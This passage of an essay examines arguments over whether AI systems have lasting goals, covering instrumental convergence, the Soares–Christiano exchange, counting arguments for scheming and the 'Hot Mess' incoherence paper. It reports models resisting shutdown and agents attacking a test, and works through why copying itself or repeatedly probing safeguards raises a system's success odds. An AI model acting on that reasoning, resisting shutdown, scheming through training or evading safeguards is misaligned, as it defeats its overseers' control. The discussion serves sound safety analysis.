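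He also proposes that designers make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while running and subject to further instructions. Any resistance to shutdown, he adds, should reduce the system's reward to zero. This is sensible, but designers of trained networks write the reward, not the goal. The agent that ran past the coin did so despite having a clear reward.

Boudry also argues against the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that defends talk of AI drives as "useful and predictive". He replies that the group assumes each system is a unified agent with coherent drives. He is right that successful prediction doesn't establish this. Saying that the agents at Hugging Face wanted to pass the test predicted a good deal about them, but it didn't imply that they would want anything the following week. One of Boudry's readers answered that agents already pursue goals, do so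 for longer as the technology improves, and may soon have fairly coherent goals over long periods. Natural selection is one way to produce persistent goals, but Boudry would have to rule out others, such as training on long tasks.

### Steps that many plans share

A system might protect itself without any evolved drive to survive, according to *instrumental convergence*, an argument associated with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it this way: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a hostile summary, takes Omohundro's point to be that for a goal-seeking system the end always justifies the means.

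Boudry thinks the argument exploits the ambiguity of the word "goal". But it can be stated without mental words:

1. Many different outcomes take a long series of steps to bring about.
2. Most such series are more likely to finish if they include keeping the machine running and keeping its access to money, computers and passwords.
3. So a procedure that chooses steps by how likely they are to produce a given outcome will tend to include these, whatever the outcome is.

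Suppose a program has a job that takes $n$ hours, and in each hour there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody switches it off. Its chance of finishing is $0.98^n$, which is 82 per cent for a ten-hour job and 13 per cent for a hundred-hour job. If it could spend the first hour copying itself to a machine that nobody will switch off, it would finish 98 per cent of the time, however long the job. For any job longer than an hour, a procedure that ranks plans by their chance of finishing will therefore rank copying first, whether the job is proving a theorem or sorting photographs.

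In the example, the argument assumes that the procedure considers actions that affect whether the program keeps running, and that it can predict their results. The procedure must also choose actions for their long-term results and keep working towards the same outcome in the meantime. Finally, the argument assumes that nothing in the ranking counts against copying.

Boudry points out that no chess engine resists being switched off, even when it is about to win, because it searches only through moves on the board. Within the game it protects its king and usually its queen, which help with almost any way of winning. His conditional goals also work in the example. If the program ranks plans by their chance of finishing *provided that nobody switches it off*, the direct plan scores 100 per cent and copying adds nothing. He is therefore right that self-protection is not an inevitable result of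 intelligence. But it requires only that a system count the risk of shutdown when it ranks plans by their chance of finishing. The models that resisted shutdown while they had maths left to do, and not afterwards, behaved as if they did this.

A reply to a reader in the Human Progress newsletter makes the related point that a missile doesn't want to preserve itself. It carries out a strategy of getting close to its target and then exploding. This is true, but the missile is still dangerous to anyone near the target. If the strategy includes dodging defences on the way, the missile will dodge them.

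### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting?

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, argued that AI systems become persistent as they become competent. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and thought this counted against the warnings. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, and that this was nearly the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

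Soares uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares argues that long tasks in the real world involve repeated surprises, so a system that completes them reliably must keep steering back towards some target, which need not be the one its makers trained it on. He expects a system that is good at getting round obstacles to treat anyone who tries to switch it off as another obstacle.

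Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that this treats two kinds of wanting as one. Suppose a model is good at answering the question "What should I do next to get X, given what has gone wrong so far?" If you connect it to some tools and keep asking, it will get round obstacles to X, so it wants X in Soares's sense. But if you ask it about Y, it will pursue Y just as well. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a want that people can't change by typing something else, and Christiano thought that moving from the first kind of wanting to the second was sleight of hand.

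Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can fully plan for a complicated world in advance, so the planner has to stay involved throughout. One commenter saw little difference between querying a model once and querying it again whenever something happens. Another suggested considering the whole system, including the program that keeps querying the model, because the system could steer events dangerously even if the model had no aim of its own. This correction is fair, and it also means that whoever controls the program can redirect the system, unless the system has already acted to prevent that.

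Another commenter compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies. The business forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without fighting for its existence. Someone replied that the owners' underlying wish for money does persist. Both points apply to the shopper, who drops her plan to go out when her flatmate comes home with milk, without trying to protect it, but still likes milk in her tea.

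Soares seems right that a long task requires steering that lasts as long as the task. The agents at Hugging Face kept working on theirs for days. But it doesn't follow that the steering will outlast the task, or that the system will resist being given a different target.

### Counting goals

Some writers try to fill this gap with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a version about AI in a 2023 report on scheming. In this version, a model with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training in order to pursue that goal later, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers that would do well in training, so other things being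 equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 examples to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums. If we picked a rule at random from all those that fit the 992 examples, it would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right about any new pair. The counting argument therefore implies that trained networks will almost never get new sums right, but trained networks do solve new problems.

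Networks that fit their training data can still fail on new cases. By rewarding such failure, other researchers produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but little better than guessing on anything else. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time on new cases. Training evidently strongly favours some of the solutions that fit over others, so we learn little by counting the solutions of each kind.

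Belrose and Pope then considered a way to rescue the argument. Some philosophers hold that it is reasonable to spread probability evenly only over the possibilities that explain the rest. If an AI system's goals explain its behaviour, that might allow us to count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals explain behaviour *goal realism*. On this view, a system is like an engine for achieving goals, with a slot that holds the goal, and changing what is in the slot redirects the whole engine. They prefer *goal reductionism*, on which a network learns many habits triggered by different contexts, and people may then summarise the pattern as a goal.

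Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system does not necessarily control what the system does. Hospital software might use a language model to propose plans for an operation and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the second program has enough plans to choose from, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick one that exploits its flaws, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than one that blackmails the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. They are probably right that this is not a scheme, but patients would die if the hospital followed the plan.

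Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Chinese is a reasonable guess, and it would be 91 per cent likely if he were equally likely to choose any restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, though the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but we have learned little about his taste in food. Likewise, we can't infer whether training favours schemers from the discovery that it favours networks that can do new sums. A schemer isn't obviously like a network that fails on new sums, because it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

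Carlsmith had already called his preferred version of the argument "not especially principled", and he welcomed direct evidence about what training favours. He also pointed out that some routes to scheming don't rely only on counting. For instance, a network might acquire a goal as a by-product of training and later behave well to protect it.

Carlsmith also defended goals as explanations of behaviour. He buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he has in mind how the ticket will get him there. That goal does more than summarise his behaviour. He agreed that scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis if AI systems are goal-directed only in a much thinner sense.

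The two sides are closer than they look. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", needed only for people who still wanted to rely on counting, and the authors said they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. Their parody seriously weakens the counting argument. It gives much less support to their estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, since refuting a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. Experiments can also partly settle whether a network has a separate slot for its goal. Editing the maze network's record of the cheese redirected the mouse, but not reliably, so that network falls somewhere between having such a slot and having none.

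### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If networks are bundles of habits, their failures should often point in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by asking models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

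$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues measure *error-incoherence*, the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer, and close to 1 if its answers scatter around the right one. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance with the kind of failure that causes industrial accidents.

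Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Models often reason longer on hard questions, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

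Model size had mixed effects on coherence. On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

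Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because it usually can't undo its first attempt and try again. They conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Critics mostly attacked the measure. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it makes so few errors that this doesn't show it couldn't pursue a goal. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. A commenter on RobertM's critique added that the measure has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently.

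Suppose a model sabotages one job in ten, always in the same way, and does the other nine properly. Score each proper job as (1, 0) and each sabotaged job as (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1), so the squared bias is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The average squared error is a tenth of $1^2 + 1^2$, or 0.2. Variance is therefore 0.18, and error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is 0.9. If the model sabotaged only one job in a hundred, error-incoherence would be 0.99. The measure would class this model's failures as almost entirely inconsistent, although they are all the same.

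Variation can also hide a constant aim. For open-ended questions about AI risk, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in meaning. By a measure like that, the shopper would look less coherent if she took a different street each day, even if she always came home with milk. The programming tasks avoid this problem because the researchers recorded which tests the finished code passed.

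*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. Even comparing answers to the same question doesn't show whether long reasoning makes a model erratic or whether a model reasons for longer once it has started to go wrong. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the paper's single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

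Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models become more capable, because a better model would follow the faulty reward more exactly. Their results are good evidence that 2025 models often failed erratically on tasks with clear right answers, but weak evidence about models that have learned to cheat.

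An erratic system can also be powerful. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed the underlying theory in 2023. According to *Notes on “the hot mess theory of AI misalignment”*, he suggested that the ability a system uses towards an objective is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. In arbitrary units, a system with an ability of 100 that is only 30 per cent coherent uses 30, more than the 9 used by a system with an ability of 10 that is 90 per cent coherent.

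### Catastrophe without a goal

Some harm does not require the system to have a goal of its own. In misuse, for example, a person supplies the goal. The obedience that Boudry and Friederich find reassuring does not protect against misuse, because an obedient system will also serve a bad owner.

Accidents can be fast and large. In August 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was dangerous because it was fast and had the authority to trade, not because it was steering towards that loss.

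Institutions can turn a small error into a disaster. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A government that let such a system order a launch, or trained its officers never to question it, could start a nuclear war without any person or machine wanting one. AI makes such failures more likely if people hand it decisions because it is usually right, and then lose the skill or the time to check them.

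Boudry adds the case of software that copies itself. A virus can do great damage even if it doesn't want to kill anybody. If copies vary and some spread better than others, selection will favour the ones that are hard to remove, even if nobody designed them to be. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Lasting goals and passing ones

It still matters a great deal whether a system has goals, and how long they last. Suppose a system can do serious harm only by getting past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the system errs at random and makes one attempt at each, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Now suppose it is steering towards something on the far side of the safeguards, and can try each one 20 times before anybody notices. Its chance of getting past a single safeguard is

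$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

and its chance of getting past all three is about $0.88^3$, or 68 per cent. These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the last. A system that learned from its failures would do better.

If people used the erratic system a million times, they should still expect its random errors to cause about 1,000 serious failures. But those failures would be unrelated, and each would give the operators a chance to improve the safeguards before the next. A system with a lasting goal could use what it gained in one attempt, such as a stolen password, to make the next one easier.

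If a model had the same harmful goal in every context, all its copies would share it and could work towards it without agreeing on anything. Blocking one way of reaching the goal would not remove it. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, since the model might behave well until release in order to pursue the goal afterwards. Developers would have to find the goal inside the network or avoid creating it.

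Goals that depend on context are easier to deal with because operators can end the task or change the instructions, and a failure in one setting need not carry over to another. But nobody can test every setting, and narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated settings, as research on emergent misalignment has shown.

A goal's dependence on context gives less protection when many copies of an AI share the context. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face didn't need a goal that lasted beyond the test, because they were all taking the same test. It also gives less protection when the context lasts a long time. If a company tells an agent to increase the company's market share and leaves it running for a year, the agent's goal may depend entirely on that instruction and still guide its actions all year.
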